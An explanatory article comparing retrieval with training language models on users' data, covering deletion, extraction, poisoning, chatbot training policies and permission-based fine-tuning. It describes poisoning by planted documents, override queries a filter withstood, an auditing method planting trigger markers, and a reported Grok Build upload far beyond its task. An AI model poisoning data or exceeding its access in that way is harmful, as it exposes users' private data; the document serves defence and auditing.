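# Training on users' data versus retrieving it: the security risks of changing a model's weights

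## Background: two ways an application can use its users' data

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies build applications on language models, such as customer-support assistants, coding tools and search over office documents, and these applications collect their users' messages, files, ratings and corrections. An application can use this data in two ways. The first is retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application looks up data relevant to a question and gives it to the model along with the question. The second is training the model on the data, which changes the model for everyone who uses it. The two methods may produce similar answers, but they differ in where the data ends up, who can get at it, and what the company can do when a user asks for it to be deleted.

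Suppose a customer of an online furniture shop writes to the support desk: "This is Dana Whitlow. The bookcase hasn't come. Please ring me on 555-0142 after six." The shop runs a support assistant built on a language model and wants to use messages like this one.

### Weights and training

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that uses them. Training sets the weights by having the model read text and predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given "Instead of turning left, she turned", an untrained model guesses almost at random. After training on millions of sentences, it favours "right", "around" or "back".

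If the model gives probability p to the token that really comes next, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls towards zero. The training program then moves every weight w a short step in the direction that lowers the error, to w − η × (the slope of the error with respect to w), where η sets the size of the step. The program uses the same calculation for a rule of grammar and a phone number. If the training text is Dana's message, the tokens to predict include 555-0142, and the step makes those digits a little more likely after the words that precede them.

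OpenAI states on the same page that its models keep no copies of their training data. This is right in the narrow sense that no row in the weights holds Dana's sentence, but the model can still output it. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks, cites work that extracted large amounts of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by prompting it repeatedly with different openings. OpenAI lists removing duplicates from its training data as a way to reduce the risk of models repeating it, which would be unnecessary if models never did so.

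### Retrieval, step by step

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, introduced it under the name retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in 2020, and its basic steps have changed little since.

The shop first stores Dana's message as a ticket. Software then indexes the ticket by cutting its text into chunks and using an embedding model to turn each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to its search service, gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens, with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring chunks, so Dana's message fits easily into one.

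When a user asks a question, the software embeds the question too and searches for the nearest vectors. This finds matches that a keyword search would miss. In OpenAI's example, the question "When did we go to the moon?" ranks a sentence about the first lunar landing highest, though they share no words, and a sentence about eating a moon cake lowest. OpenAI's service returns up to ten results unless the developer asks for more. Many systems then use a second, slower model to re-order the results.

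The developer must then add a permission filter, because search ranks documents by relevance and ignores who is asking. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) defines a secure search as one that returns document d to user u for query q only if relevance(q, d) exceeds a threshold and the policy P(u, d) returns "permit". The two Red Hat engineers tested the policy check on a store of 300 documents shared by three invented departments, with each department's users asking for another's material. Without the filter, 98 to 100% of those queries returned something the user had no right to see; with it, none did. The filter also withstood 90 queries that tried to persuade the system to ignore its rules, because it runs before the model reads anything. The test was small and synthetic, but the reason for the result also applies to larger systems.

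Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, compare three ways to enforce permissions on retrieved data. A developer can tag each chunk with its permissions and filter during the search, keep a separate collection for each group, or search everything and discard the forbidden results afterwards. They rate the last as the weakest, because the forbidden chunk has already left the store and only one check keeps it from the model. Arceo and Narsing found that filtering after the search still leaked nothing but made the results worse. The share of relevant documents among the top five fell from 100% in a store of 100 chunks to 0.2% in a store of 50,000, as other departments' documents filled the shortlist.

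Finally, the software pastes the chunks that passed the filter into the model's input next to the question, and the model writes its answer. If a support worker asks which customers are still waiting for a bookcase, the filter confirms that the worker may read Dana's ticket, the software adds the ticket to the input, and the model's answer includes Dana's name and number. The next request starts from the same weights. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word and its other office programs, likewise retrieves only what the signed-in user has permission to see, then sends the assembled input to the model.

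### Routes into the weights

The most direct route is fine-tuning on records, which means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* covers a form in which the developer supplies prompts with examples of correct responses. The shop would pair Dana's message with the reply its staff sent. Many set-ups compute the error on the reply alone, so the phone number affects the weights most when the reply repeats it ("Thanks Dana, we'll ring 555-0142 after six"). Fine-tuning datasets are small, and the training program often goes through them several times, adjusting the weights on the same digits each time. OpenAI is winding down its own fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, but a company can still fine-tune any model whose weights it can download.

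Preference tuning trains a model on judgements about answers. In the variant described in OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, the developer supplies comparisons between responses, and training makes the preferred response more likely. If the assistant drafts two replies to Dana and the support worker picks the one that confirms her number, training makes that whole reply more likely, including the digits.

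Either kind of training can also be repeated in what is called training from live use, where the company keeps updating a deployed model from what its users do and say. Cursor has done this with its code editor. Dana's message would then enter the weights in a routine update, perhaps without anyone at the shop choosing to include it.

The last route involves no decision by the shop. Suppose the support worker pastes Dana's message into a personal ChatGPT account for help with the wording. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on conversations in its services for individuals unless the user opts out, and opting out covers only new conversations. Even after opting out, a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer can send the whole conversation into training. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information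 in its datasets before training, and by default it does not train on data from its business products or its programming interface. Whether Dana's number could be used to train the provider's next general model therefore depends on the account and settings of a support worker she doesn't know.

A developer can train on users' data without changing a model's original weights by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common kind of adapter, the developer leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin tables, B × A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, which is small enough to make a separate adapter for each user practical. Salemi and Zamani (2024) trained one adapter per user in *Comparing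 Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, and warn that the more usual practice of sharing a pool of adapters among users can let one person's data influence what another sees. Across seven personalisation tasks, retrieval from the user's own documents improved results by 14.92% on average, and per-user adapters improved them by 1.07%. They attribute much of the gap to how little data each user has, which is also the main reason to share adapters.

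### Where the copies are and what deletion reaches

Suppose the shop has done all of this, and Dana asks it to delete everything it holds about her.

| Copy of the message | Who can reach it | What deletion does |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket | Staff with permission | Removes the record |
| Chunk and vector in the search index | Users who pass the filter; anyone who can read the disk | Hides the entry; the vector may stay on disk |
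| Cached answers, chat histories, logs | The user, auditors, sometimes other users | Works if the shop can trace each copy to Dana |
| Backups | Administrators | Often nothing until the backup expires |
| An adapter trained on Dana's data alone | Sessions that load it | Removes the file |
| Fine-tuned weights or a shared adapter | Everyone the model serves | Nothing, short of retraining or unlearning |

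Unlearning here means any method for removing the influence of chosen data without full retraining. Darapaneni and colleagues list eight places where an application may keep data, and fine-tuned weights are the only one where they say without qualification that erasure does not reach. Their model policy therefore forbids fine-tuning on personal data by default. They also point out that the semantic cache, which saves answers and reuses them for similar questions, is an easily forgotten copy of the data. Through it, one user can receive an answer that the model wrote for another.

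Deletion from a retrieval system is less complete than the retrieval rows suggest. OpenAI warns that search results may include content from a removed file for a short period. Culatana and Li (2026), in *Beyond Output Filtering*, found a longer-lasting problem in Faiss, a widely used search library. After they marked 70% of about 114,500 vectors as deleted, the library's own counter recorded the same 1,535,152 distance calculations whether or not the built-in filter was on. This means that the search still read the deleted vectors and only left them out of the results. No outside user could detect this, and the two Atlassian engineers treat it as a compliance failure, not a leak.

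Deleted records can leak to someone who can read the disk. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, deleted 500 of 5,000 records from the database ChromaDB through its normal interface and then recovered all 500 vectors from the index file. A model that turns vectors back into text recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places in 98 deleted Wikipedia biographies. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, so the yield depends heavily on the kind of text. Vendors of retrieval systems often handle deletion badly, though they know how to do it properly. Encrypting the vectors and destroying the key on deletion reduced recovery to zero, and rebuilding the index from the remaining records stops the search from reading deleted ones.

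### Attackers and attacks

An attacker can learn different things depending on their access to the model. An ordinary user with chat access can type prompts and read answers. Some programming interfaces also show customers the probability the model assigned to each token. Someone who has the weights, because the developer published them or a thief copied them, can run the model privately as many times as they want and compare it with the version from before fine-tuning.

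Seeing a model's probabilities makes it easier to recover data the model was trained on. Suppose training has raised the probability of each of the last four digits of Dana's number from 0.1, a blind guess, to 0.4. A chat user who prompts with the right opening words will see the full ending about once in 39 tries (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026) and cannot tell it from the wrong endings. A customer who sees the probabilities can immediately identify the digits that training made more likely.

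Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular training examples rather than general patterns. Researchers usually test for it by giving the model the start of an example and checking whether it produces the rest word for word, though some also count near matches. Extraction means recovering training data, or the documents in a retrieval store, by querying the system. Du and colleagues note that studies of extraction from fine-tuned models often assume an attacker who holds the weights from both before and after fine-tuning, which is much more access than a chat window gives. Membership inference means determining only whether a particular record was in the training data or the retrieval store. This hardly matters for a furniture shop, but for a clinic or a debt collector, the fact that Dana wrote in is itself private.

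In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds data meant to change how the system behaves for other people. The attacker can plant examples or ratings in the data used for training, or documents in the collection used for retrieval. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a planted document must be close enough to the target question for the search to select it, and misleading enough to override what the model learned in training. The attacker needs no access to the weights. A support desk that accepts messages from anyone, and indexes or trains on them, is open to poisoning by design.

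### Where the two ways mix

An application that uses only retrieval today may later train on the data it retrieves. Every answer about Dana's bookcase leaves a record in a chat history or log, with the retrieved text or the reply built from it. If the shop later fine-tunes its assistant on past conversations, the retrieved phone number enters the weights. Some providers rule this out for their own models. Microsoft, for example, stores Copilot exchanges in the user's chat history but states that it does not train its foundation models on prompts, responses or the organisational data that Copilot retrieves. Such a promise does not limit what a customer does with its own logs.

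A model with retrieval attached also keeps what it learned in training and, as Mu and colleagues describe, combines that with the retrieved text when it answers. Arceo and Narsing state that their permission filter protects what goes into the model's input but not what the weights already contain. If the shop had fine-tuned on Dana's ticket before adding the filter, a customer with no permission to see any ticket could still, in principle, get her number from the assistant.

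## How common training on users' data is

Nearly every large company that offers a chatbot to the public reserves the right in its published terms to train on what people type into it, and most promise business customers that they won't. It is harder to find out what the companies do in practice. A company can reserve the right to train on chats and never do so, or use them only to build an internal abuse detector. Training can expose one user's words to another only if it changes a model that other people use, so permission, actual training and use of the trained model by others each need their own evidence.

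### What six companies' policies permit

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, an audit by a Stanford team (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), is the best starting point on whether companies have permission to train on users' data. It covers the chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates have nearly 90% of the US market.

The companies scatter their terms across different documents, so the researchers started from each company's main privacy policy and followed its links. They then opened a new account with each chatbot and collected whatever the sign-up screens, chat window and settings pointed to. This gave them 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. They read these by hand and sorted the passages into categories, drawn mostly from California's consumer privacy law, with some from European law and some they created for AI training. A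 second team member reviewed each coder's work. They did not use language models for the coding because they were worried about errors.

King and colleagues concluded that all six companies "appear" to train on users' chats by default. They were right to hedge, because for Amazon, Google and Meta they inferred the practice from wording that only permits it. Amazon's written policies don't address the matter, and the team's own summary table lists Amazon as "Not Specified". Their conclusion about Amazon rests on a notice in the chat window that Amazon may keep and review users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Google and Meta wrote only that they could use chats for training. King and colleagues treat such wording as practice unless the company explicitly rules training out. That inference may well be correct, since a company has little reason to reserve a right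 it doesn't want.

The documents are also hard to classify. The researchers write in their main text that Google may train on images users upload and offers no clear way to opt out of chat training, but their tables show the opposite on both points.

The team found that only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training. Anthropic now says it filters or obscures sensitive data, but neither it nor OpenAI gives a figure for how much gets through. Even thorough removal would miss some personal information, because the circumstances described in a conversation can identify a person.

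### The main chatbots in late 2026

The audit describes policies as of May 2025, but also covers a later change at Anthropic. The defaults it found have not changed. Engadget's 2026 guide, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok as training on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, and Meta AI as giving US users no way to opt out. The table combines that guide with the companies' own pages.

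| Service (personal accounts) | Training by default | How long the company keeps chats | What opting out covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | In the user's history until deleted; temporary chats up to 30 days | New conversations |
| Claude | Yes, through a setting shown already on | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | New chats, and stored chats in future training runs |
| Gemini | Yes | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the setting off; up to three years if a human reviewed the chat | Future chats |
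| Microsoft Copilot | Yes for text, no for voice | 18 months | Future conversations |
| Grok | Yes | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | New conversations |
| Meta AI | Yes | As long as Meta judges it needs them | No opt-out in the US; a right to object in the EU and UK |

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* confirms that training is on for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans. The main switch is called "Improve the model for everyone". Voice has its own setting, and a separate option in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, controls whether OpenAI may train on extra context from the user's coding environment. Even with the main switch off, OpenAI may use sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted users access for sensitive security work, to improve its models.

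When "Keep activity" is on, Google saves a user's Gemini chats and uses them to develop its services, which includes training generative models. A user who turns it off also loses the saved chat history and some connected apps, whereas ChatGPT users keep their history when they opt out of training. Deleting past activity does not remove chats that a human reviewer has already seen. Google disconnects those chats from the account and keeps them for up to three years. The setting for recordings of speech and live video is off by default, but "Keep activity" covers the transcripts.

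Microsoft lets Copilot users opt out of training separately for text and voice. When users opt out, Microsoft can still use their conversations for advertising and other product improvements.

Grok has one set of terms for people who use it through the social network X and another for those who use its own app and website. xAI (2025), the company behind Grok, now called SpaceXAI, said in its terms for the app that opting out covers new conversations, and that in some regions people who use Grok without logging in cannot opt out. According to X's help page, training also covers users' public posts, and where Grok powers a feature of X, such as recommendations, opting out "does not prevent a deployed model from learning" through normal use. X doesn't explain whether this means changing the model's weights or something milder, such as recording what each user clicked.

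Meta gives users the least control over training on their data. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out, and that Meta would not use deleted chats or posts for future training. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would train on adults' public posts and people's questions to Meta AI in the EU, and that people could object to the use of their public data.

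None of these opt-outs removes data from a model that has already been trained on it. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* is the most explicit. If a user switches training off, Anthropic stops using their stored chats in future runs, but the data stays in any run that has started and in every finished model. Engadget's warning that old chats can still be used after an opt-out is therefore too broad for Claude, but it is fair for services that promise only to exclude new conversations, since their wording lets the company train next year on a chat saved last year. Deleting old chats as well as changing the setting is safer.

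### Anthropic's change: a choice with the answer filled in

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the change as giving users "the choice". *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

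Both descriptions fit the pop-up that existing users saw. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent*, it had a large black "Accept" button and a small toggle for training that was already on. Users could put off the choice with a faint "Not now" button, but Anthropic required a selection from anyone who wanted to keep using Claude after 8 October 2025. Every continuing user therefore had to choose, but those who pressed "Accept" without turning off the toggle agreed to training and to five years' storage.

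The Decoder argues that a switch set in advance cannot produce valid consent under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This objection matters less if a company relies on a legal ground other than consent. Wheeler notes that Anthropic's revised terms invoke one, "legitimate interest", and King and colleagues found that every company in their sample that mentioned the GDPR made the same claim. Regulators would then have to ask whether the company's interest outweighs the user's rights, and design details such as a button's colour would be less important.

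How common training is depends more on the default setting than on its label, since most people never change a default, as King and colleagues point out. Anthropic's change to its default probably gave it far more chats to train on than the few users had volunteered before, though the company gives no numbers.

### Ratings and other ways round an opt-out

Rating a ChatGPT response with the thumbs up or thumbs down button makes the conversation eligible for training even if the user has opted out. OpenAI writes that it "may" train on the conversation, which doesn't prove that it did. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats, but if the user saves one, the ordinary settings apply to it.

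The other companies make similar exceptions. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity and may train on it. Google's exception is broader in one respect, because feedback from someone with "Keep activity" off can include the last 24 hours of their chats. X and xAI also warn that they may train on what users choose to rate.

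The companies differ on whether the feedback they store includes retrieved documents. Suppose an assistant looks up a file in a connected Google Drive and the user then clicks thumbs down. Anthropic excludes the raw content of connected services from the feedback it stores, but includes text the user copied into the chat. Google includes content from connected apps in Gemini feedback. After one click, Google can therefore use a document to improve its services even if the document entered the model's input only through retrieval and the user doesn't own it. Outsiders can also use ratings to deliberately steer a model.

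Anthropic may also analyse conversations that its safety systems flag, and train models for its safeguards team on them, whatever the user's setting.

### From permission to a shared model

Some companies say that they do train on users' data, beyond reserving the right to. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations. Meta's disclosure about training data lists information from people's interactions among the datasets it uses to train its AI. Cursor has gone further and repeatedly retrained a deployed model on how its users reacted. There is little reason to doubt these statements, because each company is describing its own training and has some interest in appearing careful with data. The statements leave out how many chats a company used, which model was trained on them, and what was filtered out.

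Most of this training is meant to produce shared models. The name of OpenAI's setting reflects this, and Anthropic promised that participants would help improve "future Claude models". But not all learning from users puts their words in a model that strangers can question. A classifier trained on flagged chats outputs a label, so it is a poor target for someone trying to extract text. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* describes models learning from aggregated thumbs up and thumbs down, which reveal far less about any one person than a transcript does. At Google, human reviewers read a subset of chats and suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve its models. The text the model learns to write is then partly the reviewer's, though the user's question may still be included as the prompt.

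When ChatGPT or Gemini recalls a user's preferences in a later chat, it is usually drawing on stored text about that user, which does not change the model for other users. This is easy to confuse with training, but OpenAI has separate settings for the two. Turning memory off does not opt a user out of training, and ChatGPT may still recall details about a user who has opted out.

### Business customers

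OpenAI and other AI companies generally don't train on data from paying business customers by default. Anthropic makes this promise in the commercial edition of *Is my data used for model training?*, and xAI says that it doesn't use business customers' content to improve its models. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which paying organisations get by default the privacy that consumers have to turn on in their settings.

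The promise not to train on business customers' data has exceptions. OpenAI invites customers of its programming interface (API) to share their inputs, outputs, evaluation data and fine-tuning data for future training. Anthropic may train on conversations that a business user reports through the rating buttons, but the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch those buttons off. Switching them off would be sensible in any office that handles other people's records.

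Coding tools also treat individual and business accounts differently, and one person may have both. On 24 April 2026 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began training on data from individual plans of its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, unless the user opts out. The data covers prompts, suggestions and the surrounding code. The change did not apply to business and enterprise plans. The terms for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, also depend on the type of account. An engineer who uses a personal subscription on an employer's code therefore puts that code under consumer terms, as the furniture shop's support worker did with Dana's message.

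When an organisation builds an application on a provider's API, the provider will normally not train on data from the application's users, though the organisation may still do so itself.

### Organisations that build their own applications

The evidence on how often models are trained on users' data is limited, and it comes from surveys that ask how people build systems, not what data they train on. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, is the most useful academic one. It surveyed 306 practitioners about agents, meaning software in which a language model takes several steps towards a goal, and studied twenty deployed systems in depth through interviews. In about 70% of those twenty systems, the team prompted an off-the-shelf model without tuning its weights. Twenty is a small number, and teams willing to talk to researchers are not a random sample.

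Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic and in companies that sell AI infrastructure, published a much larger survey in 2024, covering 600 IT decision-makers at US companies with at least 50 employees. Adoption of retrieval had risen from 31% to 51% in a year, and only 9% of the models in production were fine-tuned. The ratio of 51% to 9% isn't meaningful, because the first figure measures adoption of a technique and the second is a share of models. The survey is also two years old in a fast-changing field, and an investor's figures deserve some suspicion, particularly about the growth of products it has money in.

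Still, the two agree that tuning the weights is less common. OpenAI's decision to wind down its fine-tuning platform fits with that, though the company may have had other reasons.

Both surveys probably overstate how often organisations fine-tune on their users' data, because only some teams that fine-tune will use customers' messages. Others may use examples their own staff wrote, text that another model generated, or product manuals. But no survey of current architecture counts the stored chat logs that an organisation may fine-tune on later.

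### Whether outsiders can check

Users can sometimes see what leaves their computer. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes a test in which the coding tool Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes its task needed. Elon Musk, SpaceXAI's chief executive, promised to delete all the user data uploaded until then. Outsiders could not measure the deletion the way they had measured the upload, or tell whether any of the data had already been used for training.

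Regulators can demand records from companies that train AI systems on personal information. King and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has acted against three such companies and made them delete both the data and the algorithms. By the time of their audit, it had not brought such a case against a large developer of language models.

An outside auditor without legal powers has to work from the model's behaviour. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026), a study done at Google, tested a way to detect when a provider promises not to train on the documents its system retrieves for customers, then uses them in preference tuning. The obvious check, hiding a random string in a document and seeing whether the model later assigns it a higher probability, barely worked, with an AUC of 0.54 where 0.5 is guessing. The kind of preference tuning studied rewards ways of answering,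 so it leaves little trace of any exact text.

So the researchers tried to teach the model a habit instead. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and adds an instruction to the question, tying the marker to some odd feature of the answer, such as a sequence of emoji or a made-up signature in capitals. The auditor then rates answers with that feature highly, but only when the marker is present. The model may learn this connection if the provider trains on the documents as well as the questions, answers and ratings. Without the documents, the model has no marker to connect with the feature.

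To test the finished model, the auditor takes new documents and measures how much the marker raises the probability of the planted feature *m*:

s = average of [log p(*m* | document with marker) − log p(*m* | same document without it)]

with the question and the start of the answer held the same. A score near zero suggests that the provider kept its promise. On one dataset, of questions about documents, the average score for models trained on the forbidden data was about 0.08, which means that the marker made the odd feature some 8% likelier. No one would notice that by chatting. The signal was much stronger in the reward model, the intermediate model that learns to predict ratings. Only about 17 to 23% of it survived into the model that customers would use.

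Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models for each of two datasets, half with the forbidden documents and half without. They set the test's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the models trained without the documents. At that threshold, it correctly flagged 67% of the models trained with them on the question-answering dataset, with an uncertainty interval of 33 to 77%, and 60% on a dataset of meeting summaries. Some models trained with the documents gave a strong signal and others gave none, so an auditor cannot count on catching a given provider by testing more carefully.

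In these results, planted examples made up 1% of the training data after the provider's filtering, and the signal vanished below 0.1%. The researchers consider 1% attainable because preference datasets can be small. They cite datasets of about 31,000 and 144,000 examples, which would require roughly 300 to 1,400 planted interactions. If a provider trained on ten million rated chats, the auditor would need 100,000 planted chats to survive filtering, a volume that starts to look like an attack on the service.

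The models were also small, with around two billion weights or fewer, and the auditor could read the probability of each token. An auditor with only a chat window could estimate these probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, but this could take a very large number of answers. If the odd feature appeared in 1% of answers, telling 1% from 1.08% would take around a quarter of a million answers with the marker and as many without.

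An alarm would also be less reliable if few providers broke their promise. On the question-answering dataset, 87% of alarms were correct, but half the models in the experiment had been trained on the data in question. If only one provider in ten broke its promise, about 43% of alarms would be correct. A stricter threshold might help, since the detection rate hardly fell as the researchers lowered the false-alarm rate towards 1%. But each dataset had only 50 models that had not been trained on the data, so a single false alarm is already a rate of 2%, and the experiment was too small to establish how the test behaves at such low rates.

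## What changes in principle when user data enters the weights

Outsiders can rarely check whether a company trains on its users' data, but they can work out what training would change. Let D be all the records an application holds, and D_v the records that user v may read. Let θ₀ be the base model's weights, fixed before the application collected any of these records. When v asks question x, the two methods compute the answer from different things:

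- with retrieval, answer = g(θ₀, x, D_v)
- with a shared trained model, answer = g(θ(D), x)

Here g is the model's calculation, including its random choices of words, and θ(D) is the set of weights produced by training on everyone's records. The retrieval formula contains only records that v may read, whereas the training formula contains everyone's records and has no term for v's permissions.

### The guarantee that retrieval can give

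*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) compares training on users' data with retrieving it, using a standard from computer security called non-interference. Suppose two collections of records, D and D′, agree on everything a user v may read and differ in any way elsewhere. A system satisfies non-interference if, for every question v asks, each possible answer has exactly the same probability whichever collection the system holds.

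Suppose D contains Dana's ticket and D′ doesn't, and v is Marcus, another customer, who may read only his own tickets. Marcus may read the same records in both collections, so a retrieval system gives him the same answers with the same probabilities. Whatever he asks, he can't learn Dana's number, or even that she wrote in. With shared training, θ(D) and θ(D′) are different weights, so his answers can differ, and an attacker can try to use the difference to infer information about her ticket.

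The guarantee holds only if the search itself is confined to D_v. If the shop searched all tickets and filtered the results afterward, other customers' tickets would push Marcus's off the shortlist, as Arceo and Narsing found with other departments' documents. His answers would get worse as those customers wrote more, which is a weak form of interference even though he never sees their text.

Once a shared model has been trained on user data, the developer can't filter that data according to who is asking. In a retrieval system, a user's ticket stays a separate object with a list of permitted readers, and software can check whether the person asking is on the list. Training discards the list and uses the ticket to adjust the same weights that every other record adjusts. Afterwards, no group of weights belongs to that ticket alone, so the developer can't switch it off when someone without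 permission asks a question.

The developer can still leave records out before training, restrict who uses the finished model, or scan its answers. A scanner could block phone numbers, but it couldn't recognise that a remark about late deliveries on one street came from tickets the user isn't allowed to read. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues write in *Permissioned LLMs* (2025) that access controls "can completely break down" when a model fine-tuned on data that had been kept separate serves people with different access rights.

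Data doesn't necessarily leak once the guarantee is lost. One ticket among a million may shift Marcus's answers too little for anyone to detect, and only experiments can show how much an attacker recovers. Differential privacy limits this shift, but Wutschitz and colleagues point out that it matches non-interference only when the limit is zero, which would mean learning nothing from the private records.

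### What follows for Dana's message

With retrieval, only people allowed to read Dana's ticket can see her message, but after shared training, potentially everyone who can query the model can. Wutschitz and colleagues conclude that only someone with access to the whole training set could safely use such a model. If the support staff can already read every ticket, they learn nothing new from the model. Marcus can read almost none of them, so any ticket in the training set could leak to him.

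A bad record also spreads further through a shared model's weights than through a retrieval system. Suppose a fraudster poses as a manager and sends the support desk a new phone number for refunds. In a retrieval system, the message can affect only people who are allowed to read it, and only when they ask something close enough for the search to select it. If a shared model is trained on the message, it can affect any user, even on questions that have little to do with refunds. Retrieval is riskier in some ways, though. A single retrieved message can take effect immediately and in full, while one training example among thousands may do nothing. An attacker may also be able to target a particular person by sharing a false document with them. Wutschitz and colleagues note that checks on training data would miss this, since the document arrives after training.

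Deleting Dana's ticket and its other stored copies removes her message from every D_v but does not change θ(D), so the shop would have to retrain the model or use unlearning. Changing permissions raises the same problem. If the shop decides that only managers may read complaints about injuries, it can add an entry to a retrieval system's permission list, but a model already trained on those complaints still serves everyone it served before.

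The shop may also want to know where an answer came from. Wutschitz and colleagues define a source as any subset of the records that would have produced the same answer by itself. A retrieval system can list the few documents it placed in the input, although this list is an upper limit because the model may have ignored some of them. For a shared model, the only subset that certainly qualifies is the entire training set. If the assistant gives a support worker the number 555-0142 from a retrieved ticket, the worker can open the ticket and see that it is Dana's. If the number comes from the weights, the worker can't tell whether it is Dana's, another customer's or invented, and the shop would not know whom to warn after a complaint.

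### Training only on what every user may read

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), all Microsoft researchers, argue in *Position* that companies should stop relying on protections that work only most of the time. They include most current defences in this group, such as removing duplicates and personal details before training, scanning a model's output for sensitive patterns, and changing the training method to discourage memorisation. None of these can show that a given answer does not draw on documents the reader isn't allowed to see. They also point out that a model can reveal a confidential policy by paraphrasing it during ordinary use, without an attack.

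Encryption also protects only with some probability, so the objection that these defences are "probabilistic" needs to be more precise. The difference is that cryptographers can estimate how long guessing a key would take, but nobody can give a comparable figure for an output filter facing an attacker who rewords the question after each refusal.

Bhatt and colleagues propose that a user should be allowed to use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its fine-tuning data. This doesn't depend on how the model behaves, because its users could already open any document it memorised. The rule applies the permission check to the model as a whole rather than to individual answers.

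Following the rule means finding a group of people and a set of documents that everyone in the group may read. Such a pair is called a biclique in graph theory. Suppose the furniture shop has 12 support workers and 20 warehouse workers. Only support workers may read the 5,000 tickets, only warehouse workers may read the 500 stock lists, and both groups may read the 1,000 delivery schedules.

| People who may use the model | Documents it may train on | People × documents |
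|---|---|---|
| Support | 6,000 | 72,000 |
| Warehouse | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 32,000 |

Bhatt and colleagues describe a tradeoff between entity coverage, meaning how many people can use the model, and document coverage, meaning how many documents it trains on. A model for everyone can train only on the delivery schedules, while a model trained on the tickets can serve only support. Finding the largest biclique is NP-complete, so no known method is both fast and always right. Their shortcut takes each distinct permission list, collects the documents that everyone on it may read, and then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It discards candidates that are too small and picks the one with the largest product of people and documents, which here is the support model.

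The rule is most restrictive for an assistant that customers use. Dana and Marcus may each read only their own tickets, so the shop could train on the help pages and the catalogue, which are open to all customers, but not on support messages. By the same reasoning, a public chatbot could not train on any private conversation. Bhatt and colleagues write about companies and don't take their rule that far, but the common defaults for consumer chatbots plainly conflict with it.

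### Copilot Tuning

Microsoft applies the rule in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets large organisations fine-tune models on their own documents. Whoever sets up a model chooses the security groups that will use it, and the software leaves out any file those groups can't open. It also suggests other groups that would allow more files to be included. Microsoft described the product in its administrator guide as an early-access preview open only to organisations with at least 5,000 Copilot licences, so experience with it is probably limited.

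A company that satisfies the rule on the day of training can break it later. Copilot Tuning trains on a snapshot of the documents and records their permissions at that moment. If the company later restricts a folder to managers, the groups chosen earlier can still use the model trained on it until someone changes the model's sharing settings. The model's owner can also widen those settings at any time, and Microsoft doesn't mention rechecking them against the training documents when that happens.

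The organisation's retention and data-loss rules also do not carry over to the snapshot. In the product's FAQ, Microsoft answers "Yes" to the question of whether data governance policies persist through training, but in the same answer it recommends that customers "treat each model as a copy of the trained data", which is the safer guide. Deleting a tuned agent deletes its model and snapshot, so a company can remove one document's influence by deleting the whole model and training a new one without it.

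Microsoft also suggests using reinforcement learning to teach a model to avoid retrieving content from sensitive sources. This may help, but Bhatt and colleagues call this sort of protection inadequate, and a permission check would reliably prevent such retrieval.

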